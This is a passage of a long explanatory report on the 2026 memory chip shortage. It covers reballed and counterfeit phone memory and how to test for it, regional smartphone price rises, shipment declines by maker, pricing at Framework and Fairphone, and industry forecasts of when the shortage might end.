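High prices made this work profitable for ordinary phone memory. Counterpoint's figures in EconoTimes, like TrendForce's, show prices more than quadrupling in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December 2025, Geerling wrote in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that small computer makers such as Libre Computer and Mono were already paying two or three times as much as before, or more, for older types of memory.

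The centre of the trade is Huaqiangbei, an electronics market district in Shenzhen. Traders there sell recovered chips for up to 60% less than new ones, according to InternetUA's *Вживана пам'ять у нових смартфонах* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of other outlets' reports. As a hypothetical example, a chip costs $6 new before the shortage and $25 afterwards, and a workshop spends $4 recovering each one. At 60% below the new price, a recovered chip sells for $2.40 before the shortage, a loss of $1.60, and for $10 afterwards, a profit of $6. If the workshop falsely sells the chip as new, it makes another $15 for very little extra work.

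Makers of cheap phones have a strong reason to knowingly buy recovered chips. Counterpoint estimated in November that memory made up 54% of the parts cost of a typical low-end phone, up from 20% a year earlier and not far below van Eck's figure. In a phone with $100 of parts, memory would therefore cost $54. If RAM accounts for $35 of that, a 60% discount on RAM saves the maker $21 per phone.

TrendForce estimated that 3–4% of smartphones in 2026 would contain reballed memory, and that the share could reach 7–9% in 2027. Most of it was 4-gigabyte LPDDR4X, for 4G phones that sell in China for less than 1,299 yuan, or about $190. Evertiq's *High DRAM prices push smartphone makers towards reballed memory* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected the practice to spread gradually to more expensive phones, but did not expect it to slow the rise in DRAM prices much. Phones with recovered chips contain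 relatively little memory. If they have 4 gigabytes each and the average phone has 8, 8% of phones account for only 4% of the DRAM phone makers use.

### Refurbished, counterfeit and "fake"

Jolla was testing for refurbished chips, though the Tom's Hardware headline about the Reuters report used the words "fake chips", which could suggest imitations that were never real memory. A used SK Hynix chip with new solder balls is still an SK Hynix chip, and it may work perfectly well. The electronics trade calls it counterfeit when somebody sells it as new.

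Some companies disclose that their phones contain used memory. In June 2026 Commodore, the revived computer brand, cut the price of its Callback 8020 flip phone by $100 to $399, according to *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100* (James, 2026). The cheaper phone comes with what Commodore calls "post consumer" memory, and customers can pay extra for new chips. Commodore also stopped including earphones, so the used memory accounts for only part of the $100. InternetUA reports that in the United States, a Reddit user noticed that the box of a new Cricket Ovation 4 phone listed "reconditioned" RAM and storage.

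If a seller discloses that memory chips are used, a phone maker can pay less for them, test more of them and set money aside for repairs. A phone maker that unknowingly pays full price for used chips can't take these precautions, and its customers may get phones with a hidden weakness. If the memory is soldered, a failed chip often means replacing the whole main board.

### Purism's five-chip lots

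Purism makes laptops, tablets, PCs and phones that it describes as privacy-respecting (Purism, 2026). They run PureOS, Purism's version of Linux, and its phone has physical switches that cut off parts such as the camera and microphone. In late November, Purism was seeking backers for a new phone, the Librem 5 v2.

By then the shortage had led Purism to buy memory chips on eBay, where a lot of five could keep its orders moving, according to Pritchard's *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (2026). Her short news item is weak evidence of how much of Purism's memory came this way, but the purchases make sense for a company with very low sales. If each device needs one DRAM chip, five chips let Purism finish five devices and bring in hundreds of dollars for each, money that would otherwise be tied up in unfinished stock. A large factory would have little use for five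 chips because its machines pick them from reels that typically hold a thousand or more, and stopping a production line to load five loose ones would cost more than the chips are worth.

Buying this way also means dealing with many sellers. A hundred devices could require 20 lots from 20 sellers. If one seller in 20 is dishonest, Purism has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of buying from at least one dishonest seller. Purism can also learn almost nothing about one seller from a good result with another, whereas Jolla can build up a record of each supplier over several large deliveries. eBay generally refunds buyers whose goods do not match the listing, but buyers usually have about a month to complain, and a heat-damaged chip can take longer than that to fail.

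### What each test can find

Besides selling used chips as new, counterfeiters can sand off a chip's markings and print a different part number or a more recent date. They can also label a chip with a higher capacity or speed than it has. Some chips that fail the manufacturer's own tests also reach the market because someone sells them instead of scrapping them.

No single test catches all of these. The AS6171 standards for examining suspect parts, from the engineering standards body SAE International, include methods for visual inspection, X-rays, opening the package and electrical testing. The table adds two checks useful for memory: reading the chip's identification data and the wear record of flash storage.

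| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope and solvent | Sanded surfaces, reprinted markings, old flux, uneven solder balls | A used chip after careful cleaning and reballing |
| X-ray | The wrong internal wiring or number of stacked chips; gaps in the solder | A used chip of the correct model |
| Opening the package | Silicon from a different manufacturer or model | Age; the test also destroys the chip |
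| Identification data | A manufacturer, type or capacity that does not match the label | A used chip; storage with altered firmware |
| Flash wear record | Heavy earlier use | Light use; a record that someone has reset |
| Electrical and temperature stress | Missing capacity, low speed, weak memory cells | A used chip that still works well |

Visual inspection usually comes first because it is quick and cheap. A solvent may dissolve newly printed markings but not the original laser engraving, and a microscope can show flux, the chemical that helps solder flow, left over from an earlier board. An X-ray then shows the inside without damaging the chip, but the engineer needs a genuine chip for comparison. Dissolving the plastic package with acid is more conclusive because it exposes the silicon, which usually carries the manufacturer's tiny markings. This makes the chip unusable, which costs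 almost nothing for a buyer who opens three out of 2,000, but a buyer who opens one out of five is left with four chips that are each effectively 25% more expensive.

Testers can help detect falsely labeled LPDDR chips by having a phone's processor read the manufacturer and capacity from the chip itself, because reprinting the package does not change that data. Storage is easier to falsify because its controller runs firmware, which a counterfeiter can program to report 256 gigabytes on a 64-gigabyte drive. The drive will appear normal until the owner fills the first 64 gigabytes. To catch this, a tester writes known data to the drive's full reported capacity and reads it all back.

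False speed markings are harder to catch at room temperature. Manufacturers sort finished chips by the speed at which they run reliably, but a slower chip may run without errors at a faster setting while it is cool. It is more likely to make errors in a hot phone, so engineers test it at its highest rated temperature. Heat also makes DRAM cells lose their charge faster, which exposes weak cells in chips that the factory should have rejected.

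### Why used DRAM is harder to recognise than used flash

Flash memory stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. Erasing and rewriting a cell slightly damages this layer, so the controller counts the erasures and spreads them across the chip. The eMMC and UFS storage in phones can report an estimate of how much of its rated life has been used, in steps of 10%. A chip sold as new that reports 30–40% has been in another device.

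The wear record is better at identifying heavily used storage than at proving that storage is new. If 256 gigabytes of flash can be rewritten 3,000 times, it can take 768 terabytes of data. A phone that saves 20 gigabytes a day for four years writes about 29 terabytes. Even if the controller's background writes double that, the phone has used less than 8% of the flash's rated life, and the chip still reports the lowest wear step.

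Someone with the right software may also be able to reset the record, as has happened with hard disks. In early 2025 the German publisher Heise reported that shops had sold used Seagate disks as new after someone had reset their standard usage data. A second log on the disks still showed thousands of hours of operation.

DRAM has no such record. It stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and renews that charge many times a second, and ordinary reading and writing cause hardly any wear. Its transistors do age, particularly in heat, but in a healthy chip this aging can affect performance less than the normal variation between two new chips. Testers can therefore learn little about how long a chip has been in use by measuring its performance.

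In *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026), an engineer at a South Korean chip-testing company made a similar point, saying that a recovered LPDDR4X chip can perform as well as a new one, but "you don't know what it's been through". The heat used to detach a chip can leave microscopic cracks or damage its internal connections. Small cracks may not cause errors at first, but they can grow as the phone warms up and cools down every day, so a chip can pass a short test and fail months later.

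Recyclers expect a recovered chip to last about two more years, according to InternetUA. That may be acceptable to the buyer of a very cheap phone, but it would be a serious problem for Fairphone, which gives a five-year warranty.

If the storage record of a combined package shows wear, a buyer can tell that the DRAM is used too, because the two have been in the same package since the factory. This check doesn't work for the phones Jolla builds on its other motherboard layout, which takes separate chips.

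Jolla's stress tests are better at finding bad chips than used ones. A used chip in good condition could pass, and Jolla would have paid the price of a new one. But the tests should catch many of the chips most likely to fail early, which matter most to Jolla's customers.

### How many chips to test

Testing every chip thoroughly takes time and equipment, so a firm with a large delivery tests a random sample. If 5% of a delivery is bad, each chip tested has a 95% chance of being good. The chance that all of 60 tested chips are good is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is the rest:

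1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

With five chips, it is only 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

| Share of bad chips | Chance of finding one in 5 tests | Chance of finding one in 60 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 59 |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | 14 |

The number of tests needed barely depends on the size of the delivery, as long as the delivery is much larger than the sample. This favours bigger buyers. A sample of 60 would be 6% of the chips Jolla needed for its first September run of 1,000 phones, but only 0.06% of the chips needed for a run of 100,000.

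A clean sample doesn't prove that a delivery is clean. If 1% of the chips for those 1,000 phones were bad, 60 tests would miss the problem more than half the time, and about ten customers would get a bad chip. The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a bad chip. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding a problem with 60 tests when 5% of the chips are bad falls from 95% to 78%. If the test can't distinguish a used DRAM chip from a new one, testing more chips doesn't help.

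The sample must also be random. A seller can put new chips at the start of a reel and used ones further in, so a buyer who tests the first 60 may see only new ones. But if a seller fills a whole reel with refurbished chips, a buyer who can recognise them needs to test only one.

The 23% figure applies to a sample of five chips from a large mixed delivery. A company that buys only five chips can test them all and avoid the sampling problem, but it still depends on the quality of its tests and has to repeat them for every lot.

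A small firm that finds a bad chip can reject the delivery and reorder, which delays its phones, perhaps by months. The delay is short only when another supplier can deliver soon. Alternatively, the firm can test every remaining chip and use those that pass, which keeps production going but may let some weak chips through.

### Why fraud is hard to count

TrendForce's 3–4% is an estimate of reuse, not fraud. It covers brands that knowingly choose reballed memory to save money, though some of their customers may not know what is in the phone.

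Nobody knows how many used chips sellers passed off as new in 2025 and 2026. Any count would depend on buyers testing their chips, recognising the problem and reporting it, and used DRAM is hard to detect without very careful inspection. A small firm that finds refurbished chips also has reasons to keep quiet, since a public complaint could worry its customers and lose it a supplier. Jolla's decision to test every delivery is good evidence that it considered the risk real, but not of how often the problem occurs.

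## How far phone prices rose in 2026

By early September 2026, phones already on the market cost 15% more on average than at the start of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Existing Smartphone Prices Climb About 15% in 2026* (2026). The firm tracks the retail prices of more than 4,000 active models. Over 40% of models had gone up in price, a first for the industry, and some cost nearly twice as much. New phones cost 25% more than equivalent models had a year earlier.

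The 15% figure doesn't show how much a typical affected phone went up. If it is a simple average over all models, and the other 60% kept their prices, the affected phones rose by about 37% on average. If best-selling phones count for more, that number could be quite different, and Counterpoint doesn't explain how it weights them. The figures also stop before the autumn launches.

### Same phone, new phone, average phone

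A price increase is harder to judge when a new model replaces an old one than when an existing phone goes up in price, because the phone has changed too. Fairphone's Gen. 6+, for instance, cost 8% more than its predecessor had at launch but came with more RAM. If a replacement had less memory than its predecessor, the difference in price would understate the real increase.

The average selling price is the total spent on phones divided by the number sold, so it also depends on which phones people buy. Suppose a shop sells six phones at $100 and four at $600. It takes in $3,000, an average of $300 per phone. The next year it can get only three of the cheap phones, and it sells all three along with four of the expensive ones. It takes in $2,700 from seven phones, an average of $386. The average has risen 29%, although neither model's price has changed.

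The average phone price also rises when customers choose better phones. It passed $400 for the first time at the end of 2025, partly because more people were buying premium models, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Notebookcheck.

On 2 December 2026, IDC forecast that the average selling price of phones would rise 28.7% that year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports that IDC attributed the increase to makers passing on costs and to the shrinking share of cheap phones. IDC's dollar forecast for 2027, given in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), implies averages of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026.

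A rough calculation can separate the effect of losing cheap phones from the effect of price rises. IDC's totals imply that makers shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025 and would ship 1.09 billion in 2026, or 177 million fewer. If the missing phones would all have sold for about $130, losing them raises the average price from $455 to $508, or 12%. Prices of the remaining phones would then have to rise 15% to bring the average to $585.

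The remaining 15% matches Counterpoint's figure for existing phones partly by luck, because it also includes the effect of expensive new models and customers trading up. For example, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) puts the average price of Apple's first folding iPhone above $2,550. If Apple sells 8 million of them in 2026 to people who would otherwise have spent $1,100, the phone adds about $11, or more than 2%, to the world average price.

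It is reasonable to assume that most of the missing phones were cheap. Makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and IDC found that shipments of these phones fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. But the loss of cheap phones can't explain the whole rise in the average price, because on its own it would reduce total spending. Spending fell by 10% in the shop example, while IDC's December forecasts imply that total spending on phones would rise by about 11%.

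### Why prices rose more in India than in the United States

| Market | Average rise for existing phones, 2026 to early September |
|---|---|
| India | 21% |
| Asia Pacific | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 18% |
| Latin America | 16% |
| China | 10% |
| Europe | 7% |
| United States | 5% |

Counterpoint Research attributes the gap mainly to the kinds of phones people buy. Cheap and mid-range models, which are most exposed to memory prices, dominate sales in India and the other markets near the top of the table. Business Standard's *India sees sharpest rise in mobile phone retail prices globally in 2026* (2026) gives the same reason.

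The sizes of the increases fit this explanation. If every maker raised its prices by $30 to cover the same extra memory cost, a $150 phone would cost 20% more and a $600 phone 5% more, close to the Indian and American figures. Americans also buy unusually expensive phones. In the first quarter of 2026, 60% of the phones shipped in North America cost more than $800, according to IDC (2026).

The American figure understates what buyers faced because the table leaves out new models, which accounted for most price increases in the United States, Europe and China. Apple had kept iPhone prices steady, but Counterpoint expected the iPhone 18 series to cost more.

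Counterpoint also mentions American phone contracts, which spread the price of a phone over monthly payments. A $90 increase over 36 months adds $2.50 a month. This helps explain why American customers noticed the increases less, but not why retail prices rose less. If anything, a company can charge more when customers notice increases less.

Competition may partly explain China's 10% figure. Huawei held its prices steady there while rival makers raised theirs, and its worldwide shipments grew 19.9% in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). Rivals that raised prices too far risked losing customers to Huawei. Exchange rates could also matter, since phone makers generally pay for memory in dollars and sell phones in local currency, but Counterpoint doesn't discuss them.

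### Price rises that don't show on the label

A maker can keep a phone's price the same but reduce its memory and storage. In February, IDC expected some phones with 12 GB of RAM and 256 GB of storage to be replaced by phones with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, according to itiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. Jolla later charged €100 for the same difference in memory and storage. At that rate, the extra memory and storage would add 20% to the price of a €500 phone.

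By September, phone makers were already cutting features to control costs. Counterpoint Research listed less storage, simpler cameras and the return of 4G models among the common ways they did this, but it didn't count how many phones each one affected.

Some of these cuts matter more than others. Few owners would miss the extra low-resolution camera that many cheap phones have for close-ups or for judging distance, but a worse main camera affects almost every photo. A 4G phone uses cheaper radio parts and can use an older processor, which may also work with older types of memory. But its owner gets slower downloads in places with good 5G coverage, and the phone may become outdated sooner. IDC reports that Chinese makers were using 4G versions and repackaged older models to keep selling phones for under $200.

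Makers also withdrew their cheapest versions. In November, Counterpoint reported that they were offering fewer low-memory models and raising minimum specifications along with prices, according to 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). Suppose a phone costs $300 with 128 gigabytes of storage and $340 with 256. If the maker drops the 128-gigabyte version, the phone's lowest price rises 13% even though neither version's price has changed, and buyers who don't need the extra storage have to pay for it.

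Counterpoint found that smaller promotions had also raised the prices people paid in Latin America. If a $300 phone usually sells at 15% off, customers pay $255. Ending the discount raises what they pay by 18% without changing the list price.

### How many fewer phones makers shipped

Counterpoint, IDC and a third market-research firm, Omdia, count shipments, the phones that makers send to shops, distributors and network operators. Shipments can exceed sales for months if shops build up stock, and such a build-up probably made early 2026 look better than it was. ICTbusiness' *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* reports that makers shipped phones early to get ahead of price rises, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Market to Fall 14% in 2026* (2026) reports that stocks grew during the first half of the year.

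The table gives changes from a year earlier.

| Period | Type | Counterpoint | IDC | Omdia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q26 | count | down 3.1% | – | – |
| 2Q26 | count | – | down 7.4% | down 6% |
| 3Q26 | count | down 20% | down 22% (preliminary) | down 20% |
| All of 2026 | latest forecast | down 13.9% | down 14.0% | down 12.2% |

The third-quarter shipment counts come from Singh's *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (2026), IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*, which reports Omdia's count. The counts are close, with IDC's at 255.3 million phones and Omdia's at 254.7 million.

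Omdia's annual forecast, reported in Telecompaper's *Smartphone prices to hit record high as volumes fall 12% in 2026*, predates the third-quarter collapse. The other two are from late November and early December, so they mostly describe phones that makers had already shipped.

In December 2025, Counterpoint expected smartphone shipments to fall only 2.1% in 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *Counterpoint Revised Down Its 2026 Smartphone Forecasts*. By February it expected a fall of 12.4%, and by August 14.3%. IDC was the most pessimistic in August, when it forecast a fall of 16.7% for the year and 27.2% for the second half. The third quarter was less bad than IDC had expected, which probably explains much of the improvement in its December 2026 forecast. IDC also noted in October that some makers had raised their production plans because they expected parts to become harder to get in 2027.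 Phones built for that reason may count as 2026 shipments but not sell until later.

IDC's December forecast still allows for a very poor holiday season. It puts the year's total at 1.09 billion phones. Subtracting IDC's counts for the second and third quarters leaves about 558 million for the first and fourth quarters combined, compared with about 641 million a year earlier. If first-quarter shipments fell 3.1%, as Counterpoint found, fourth-quarter shipments would have to fall about 22%, as much as in the third quarter.

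### Large makers and small ones

Size alone didn't protect phone makers. Shipments from Xiaomi, the world's third-largest, fell by more than 25% in the second quarter, while the two larger companies grew.

| Maker | 2Q26, IDC count | 3Q26, Omdia count from Semiconductor Today | All of 2026, Counterpoint forecast from 凤凰网 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | up 8.1% | down 5% | down 1% |
| Apple | up 14.9% | flat | down 1% |
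| Xiaomi | down 26.4% | down 29% | – |
| OPPO | down 17.1% | down 39% | – |
| vivo | down 19.6% | – | – |
| All other makers | down 13.1% | – | – |
| Whole market | down 7.4% | down 20% | down 13.9% |

The clearest difference between the winners and losers is the price of their phones. IDC estimated in August that memory made up over 65% of the parts cost of low-end phones, more than van Eck's figure. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo rely heavily on phones under $200, and IDC reports that Xiaomi was choosing to sell fewer of them to protect its profits. Part of its decline was therefore intentional, though it would not have cut those sales if the phones were still profitable. IDC adds that when cheap brands raise their prices, many customers prefer to pay a little more for a premium brand, especially with interest-free credit.

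Buying power also helped. IDC credits Apple and Samsung with securing memory early. Xiaomi was also a very large customer, with 42.4 million phones in the second quarter of 2025 against Apple's 48.5 million, so volume alone can't explain the difference. Apple earns far more on each phone, so it can afford to pay more for the same chip.

Samsung also has the advantage of making its own memory. Counterpoint Research reports that this gives Samsung more reliable supply and that the company may accept lower profits on phones to gain market share. Its phones still use chips that it could have sold elsewhere at a high price. But when memory prices rise, its chip business earns more, which offsets some of the damage to its phone business. Other phone makers don't have this protection, though Apple, which makes no memory, still did better than Samsung in both quarters.

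There is less evidence that other lines of business helped. Xiaomi had expected its other businesses to limit the damage, and they may have supported its profits, but they didn't stop its phone shipments from falling. Apple held iPhone prices steady even though the iPhone brings in more than half of its revenue.

Smaller makers lost market share, but in the second quarter they did better than the big sellers of cheap phones. Companies outside the top five fell from 29.6% of the market to 27.7%. Together they shipped 11.6 million fewer phones than a year earlier, while Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo shipped 22.3 million fewer.

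The "other makers" group is a poor measure of small firms, though, because it includes Huawei and Google, which both grew. Counterpoint put Google's growth at 16%, according to ICTbusiness' *Smartphone Shipments Slump to Lowest Q2 Level in 13 Years*. If Huawei and Google together shipped 15 million phones in the second quarter of 2025 (an invented figure) and then grew by 18%, shipments from the rest of the group would have fallen by about 20%, much the same as vivo's.

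The third quarter was worse. DoNews' *Omdia：2026年第三季度全球智能手机市场下滑20%* gives Samsung 23% of the market, Apple 22%, Xiaomi 12% and OPPO 9%. Combined with Omdia's growth rates, these shares imply that all other makers, including vivo, shipped about 28% fewer phones than a year earlier, close to Xiaomi's decline and much steeper than the overall market's 20%.

In February, IDC expected smaller makers to leave the market, according to ICTbusiness' *Smartphone Market Forecast to Decline 13 Percent in 2026*. In August, IDC said small Android brands that depend on entry-level phones were the most vulnerable. Fairphone and Jolla don't fit that description, since their phones cost about €650 in September, above the world average price.

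They are also far too small to affect these statistics. IDC rounds its shipment figures to the nearest 100,000 phones, and Jolla hoped to deliver 20,000 in the whole year.

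## September to December 2026: refunds, new price rises and forecasts

Prices at a single small firm could move unevenly in ways that market averages don't show. On 8 September Framework cut the price of memory for its newest laptop and began refunding customers who had paid more. Three weeks later it raised the prices of some older laptops, and in November it raised the prices of three sizes of DDR5 module. In December Fairphone raised the European prices of both its phones by €100 each.

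### Framework's refunds

The September price cut reversed part of the July increase, which came when Framework ran short of large LPCAMM2 modules for the Laptop 13 Pro and moved some customers to smaller ones. Patel wrote that the company had since secured a limited quantity of 32- and 64-gigabyte modules from Micron at a lower cost, though still above the launch level. The new price is therefore somewhere between $439 and $800 for a 32-gigabyte module, and between $849 and $1,600 for a 64-gigabyte one.

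Framework automatically refunded the difference to customers whose laptops had shipped at the higher price, and lowered the price for customers still waiting in batches up to the tenth, who could change their orders to 32 or 64 gigabytes. Owners of a DIY laptop that had already shipped could swap their memory module, and Framework paid for the return shipping. A customer whose order Framework had cut from 64 to 32 gigabytes in July could therefore get 64, but for more than the $849 they had first agreed to pay.

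On 29 September Framework received more modules at the same price. It extended the price cut to all remaining pre-orders and to new customers, and warned that the price would go up again if it couldn't find more once these sold out.

Customers still waiting for their orders could have cancelled and reordered at the lower price, so Framework gave up little by charging them that price. Refunding the difference to customers who already had their laptops cost more. If 500 of them had paid $800 for a module and the new price was $650, the refunds would total $75,000.

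Since July, Framework had followed a pricing rule that favoured the customer. When a module's price fell, Framework lowered the price of orders it had not yet shipped. When the price rose, those orders kept the old price unless the customer edited the memory in the order. Suppose 1,000 customers order a $400 module that Framework has not yet bought. If the module's cost rises by $80, Framework pays the extra $80,000 itself. If the cost falls by $80, Framework passes the saving on to the customers. A small firm can afford such a promise only if it already has the right modules in stock.

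The cheaper modules are weak evidence that memory prices had begun to fall, since contract prices for phone and laptop memory were still rising that quarter. Patel did not explain why the modules cost less. A memory maker may have had some left over after another customer cancelled an order, or the supplier that doubled its price in July may have been asking more than others.

### Why prices fell and rose at the same firm

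Framework keeps a separate stock of parts for each product and bases a module's price on the weighted average cost of that stock. Module prices for two products can therefore move in opposite directions even when market prices don't change.

Suppose DDR5 costs $16 per gigabyte all autumn, and a firm is selling modules it bought at $13. When those run out, it has to raise its DDR5 price by 23%. In the same month, it finds a batch of LPCAMM2 at $20 per gigabyte to replace stock that cost $25, and cuts its LPCAMM2 price by 20%.

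The table shows Framework's main changes from July, all from Patel's post. SN850X and SN7100 are SSD models.

| Date | Lower prices | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 48GB DDR5 module; 8TB SN850X; 1TB SN7100 | 16GB DDR5 module; 1TB SN850X; 4TB SN7100; LPCAMM2 for new orders |
| 8 September | LPCAMM2 for shipped orders and batches up to the tenth | Core Ultra X9 processor |
| 29 September | LPCAMM2 for all other orders | Some ready-built Laptop 13 and Laptop 16 models |
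| 6 November | – | 16GB, 32GB and 48GB DDR5 modules; cheapest ready-built Laptop 12 models |

Framework lowered the price of its 48-gigabyte module in July and raised it in November. In between, it kept its DDR5 prices steady by selling from inventory, but by November it had used up some of the cheaper stock. Even then, its 16- and 32-gigabyte modules cost about the same as in shops, and its 48-gigabyte module cost less.

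Ready-built laptops change price at different times from separate parts because the laptops' memory and SSDs date from when the factory assembled them. Framework can sell a finished batch at the old price, but the next batch contains newer, more expensive parts. The price of its ready-built Laptop 13 therefore rose in September, while separate DDR5 modules stayed the same price until November. The original stock of 8-gigabyte Laptop 12s also lasted until November.

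A few large orders can use up cheap stock early. In May, companies placed large orders for the 128-gigabyte Framework Desktop on top of ordinary sales. Together, these used up the machines Framework had built with cheaper memory, so it raised the price only two weeks after its regular monthly update.

### Fairphone's €100 increase in Europe

Fairphone made one large price change instead of many small ones. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in early December that the company had raised the Gen. 6 from €599 to €699 (17%) and the Gen. 6+ from €649 to €749 (15%). *Fairphone Gen 6, Gen 6 Plus get a price hike* (Simons, 2026) reports that Fairphone confirmed the increases and attributed them solely to the memory shortage. The Gen. 6 now cost 27% more than in the spring, when it was available for €549.

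Fairphone said the increase was in line with those of other mid-range phones. It was about twice the 7% average that Counterpoint had found for existing phones in Europe, but Counterpoint's figures stop in early September, before Fairphone and other makers raised their prices that autumn.

After Dutch sales tax, Fairphone receives about €83 of the extra €100. TrendForce forecasts that prices will rise 10–15% for DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash in the last quarter of 2026. If the memory and storage in a Gen. 6+ cost $205, as in the earlier rough estimate, those rises would add $20–40, less than half of the extra amount Fairphone receives. Fairphone was therefore probably catching up with earlier increases that it had avoided or absorbed.

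The increase also doesn't depend on how much memory each phone has. If DRAM had gone up by €8 per gigabyte, the Gen. 6 with 8 gigabytes would cost €64 more to make and the Gen. 6+ with 12 would cost €96 more. Fairphone added €100 to both. Memory costs could still be the only reason for the rise, but the company seems to have chosen a round figure for its whole range. Framework, by contrast, prices each module size separately.

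Shops had not yet adopted the new list price by 8 December. Brecher found the Gen. 6+ at Amazon's German store for €599 with a €50 coupon, €150 below the new list price, and expected retailers to take several weeks to sell their old stock. He thought the phone was poor value at €749 because its screen is dim, its battery is small and it isn't waterproof, though he praised its long software support and repairable design.

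The sharper complaint was that only Europeans had to pay more. The American price of the Gen. 6+ stayed at $649.99, and Fairphone told Simons that it had no plans to raise it "in the near future". Westphal (2026), in *Unfaire Preiserhöhung?*, found the memory explanation reasonable but wrote that European customers would struggle to understand why they alone should bear the cost. He added that Fairphone had not commented on this. Simons also sympathised with annoyed Europeans, but both articles give a journalist's view and neither quotes a buyer.

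Part of the difference comes from tax, which European prices include and American prices usually don't. If a euro were worth $1.15, the Gen. 6+ would have cost $617 before Dutch tax in November and $712 in December, compared with $650 in the United States. Fairphone had only begun selling the phone there in August, so it may have been reluctant to raise the price so soon.

### Chips secured, but not their price

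In his September post, van Eck criticised companies that responded to the shortage by cutting specifications or by raising prices "quietly". He wrote that Fairphone had shown it could deliver better hardware "without asking users to compromise". That was a fair description for people who bought the Gen. 6+ at €649 in its first 16 weeks. By December, buyers had to compromise on price but not on specification, as the phone cost 25% more than the Gen. 6 had at its launch and had 4 GB more RAM and a faster processor.

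Events in the autumn were more consistent with his narrower claim, that good relationships kept Fairphone supplied. Fairphone kept both phones on sale and, unlike Jolla with its standard model, did not reduce the memory in either.

Suppliers have much less reason to hold down a small customer's price than to keep supplying it. A memory maker loses almost nothing by selling to Fairphone at the market price instead of to somebody else, but charging $3 per gigabyte below the market for the RAM in 100,000 Gen. 6+ phones would cost it $3.6 million. The American cloud companies could get limits on price rises because they offered enormous orders over several years. Fairphone had only goodwill and a small order to offer, so it is unsurprising that its suppliers would keep delivering but charge more.

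The relationships may also have kept the price down for some months before December, but outsiders can't separate that benefit from the benefit of buying early.

### Forecasts from chipmakers and analysts

By early August 2026, Samsung's chief financial officer was predicting that the shortage would probably deepen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028 (AFP, *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*, 2026). At the end of October, both Samsung and SK Hynix expected shortages to last for years despite higher spending on factories (Wang, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, 2026). The companies blamed AI demand and increasingly complex manufacturing, which slows the addition of new capacity.

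Memory makers know their own order books and construction plans best, but they also profit when customers fear a long shortage, because frightened customers sign long contracts at high prices. The small device makers that Reuters interviewed in September were also preparing for years of scarcity. They benefit from lower memory prices, though a long shortage helps them explain their own price rises.

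The research firm IDC sells forecasts to the industry and has no memory to sell, but its date for relief kept moving back.

| IDC forecast | Market | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | Phones | Memory prices stable by mid-2027 |
| 12 March 2026 | PCs | Shortage lasts well into 2027 |
| After the first quarter of 2026 | PCs | Nothing meaningful before the end of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Phones | No recovery before 2028 |
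| 2 December 2026 | Both | Second half of 2028 |

The February forecast comes from Popal and Jeronimo (2026), the March one from Ubrani and Reith (2026), and the next two from an undated IDC page on PCs and IDC's third-quarter phone figures. Stable prices and easier supply are not quite the same, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Even so, forecast relief was about 16 months away in February and about 19 months away in December.

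IDC's forecast for 2027 phone shipments changed just as much, from growth of about 2% in February to a fall of 12.6% in December. The December forecast of 953 million phones would make 2027 the first year below a billion since 2012, and Gangwar reports that it was 72 million lower than the August forecast. IDC expected the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5%, with every major brand raising prices by 10–30%. It expected PC shipments to fall 11.2% to 227 million, the lowest since 2005, and PC prices to rise 15.7%.

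Most of the decline would be in cheap phones. IDC now expected makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025, according to 凤凰网. iPhone shipments would fall only 2.8%, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. IDC forecast that total shipments would grow 3.1% to 982 million phones in 2028, still 23% fewer than in 2025.

Counterpoint expected phone shipments to fall 6% in 2027, less than IDC forecast, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). A 6% fall from IDC's 2026 total would put 2027 shipments about 70 million phones above IDC's forecast. Counterpoint analyst Yang Wang said the industry had expected 2026 to be the low point, but memory had stayed scarcer than anticipated.

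In August, though, IDC had been too pessimistic about 2026 phone shipments, so its date for relief could also move forward again. The longest forecast, that the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030, deserves less weight than the others because it relies on unnamed industry sources whom Gangwar cites second-hand.

### Reasons the shortage could end sooner

New factories for conventional memory could ease the shortage when they open, which was due to happen in 2027 or 2028. But IDC expected their output to go to AI and servers first, and to phone and laptop makers only after that demand was met.

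Chinese memory makers are more likely to help small device makers directly. In February, IDC (2026) mentioned smaller Chinese suppliers as a possible source of relief. The largest, ChangXin Memory Technologies, was the world's fourth-biggest memory maker when it listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July. James Zhao of Omdia told AFP that ChangXin still trailed its rivals in the most advanced technology, but that the shortage could give it an advantage in conventional DRAM. If ChangXin uses the money from the listing to build factories, which take at least two years, the extra chips would not arrive before mid-2028, which is no earlier than IDC's own date.

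Contract prices were still rising in late 2026, but much more slowly than at the start of the year.

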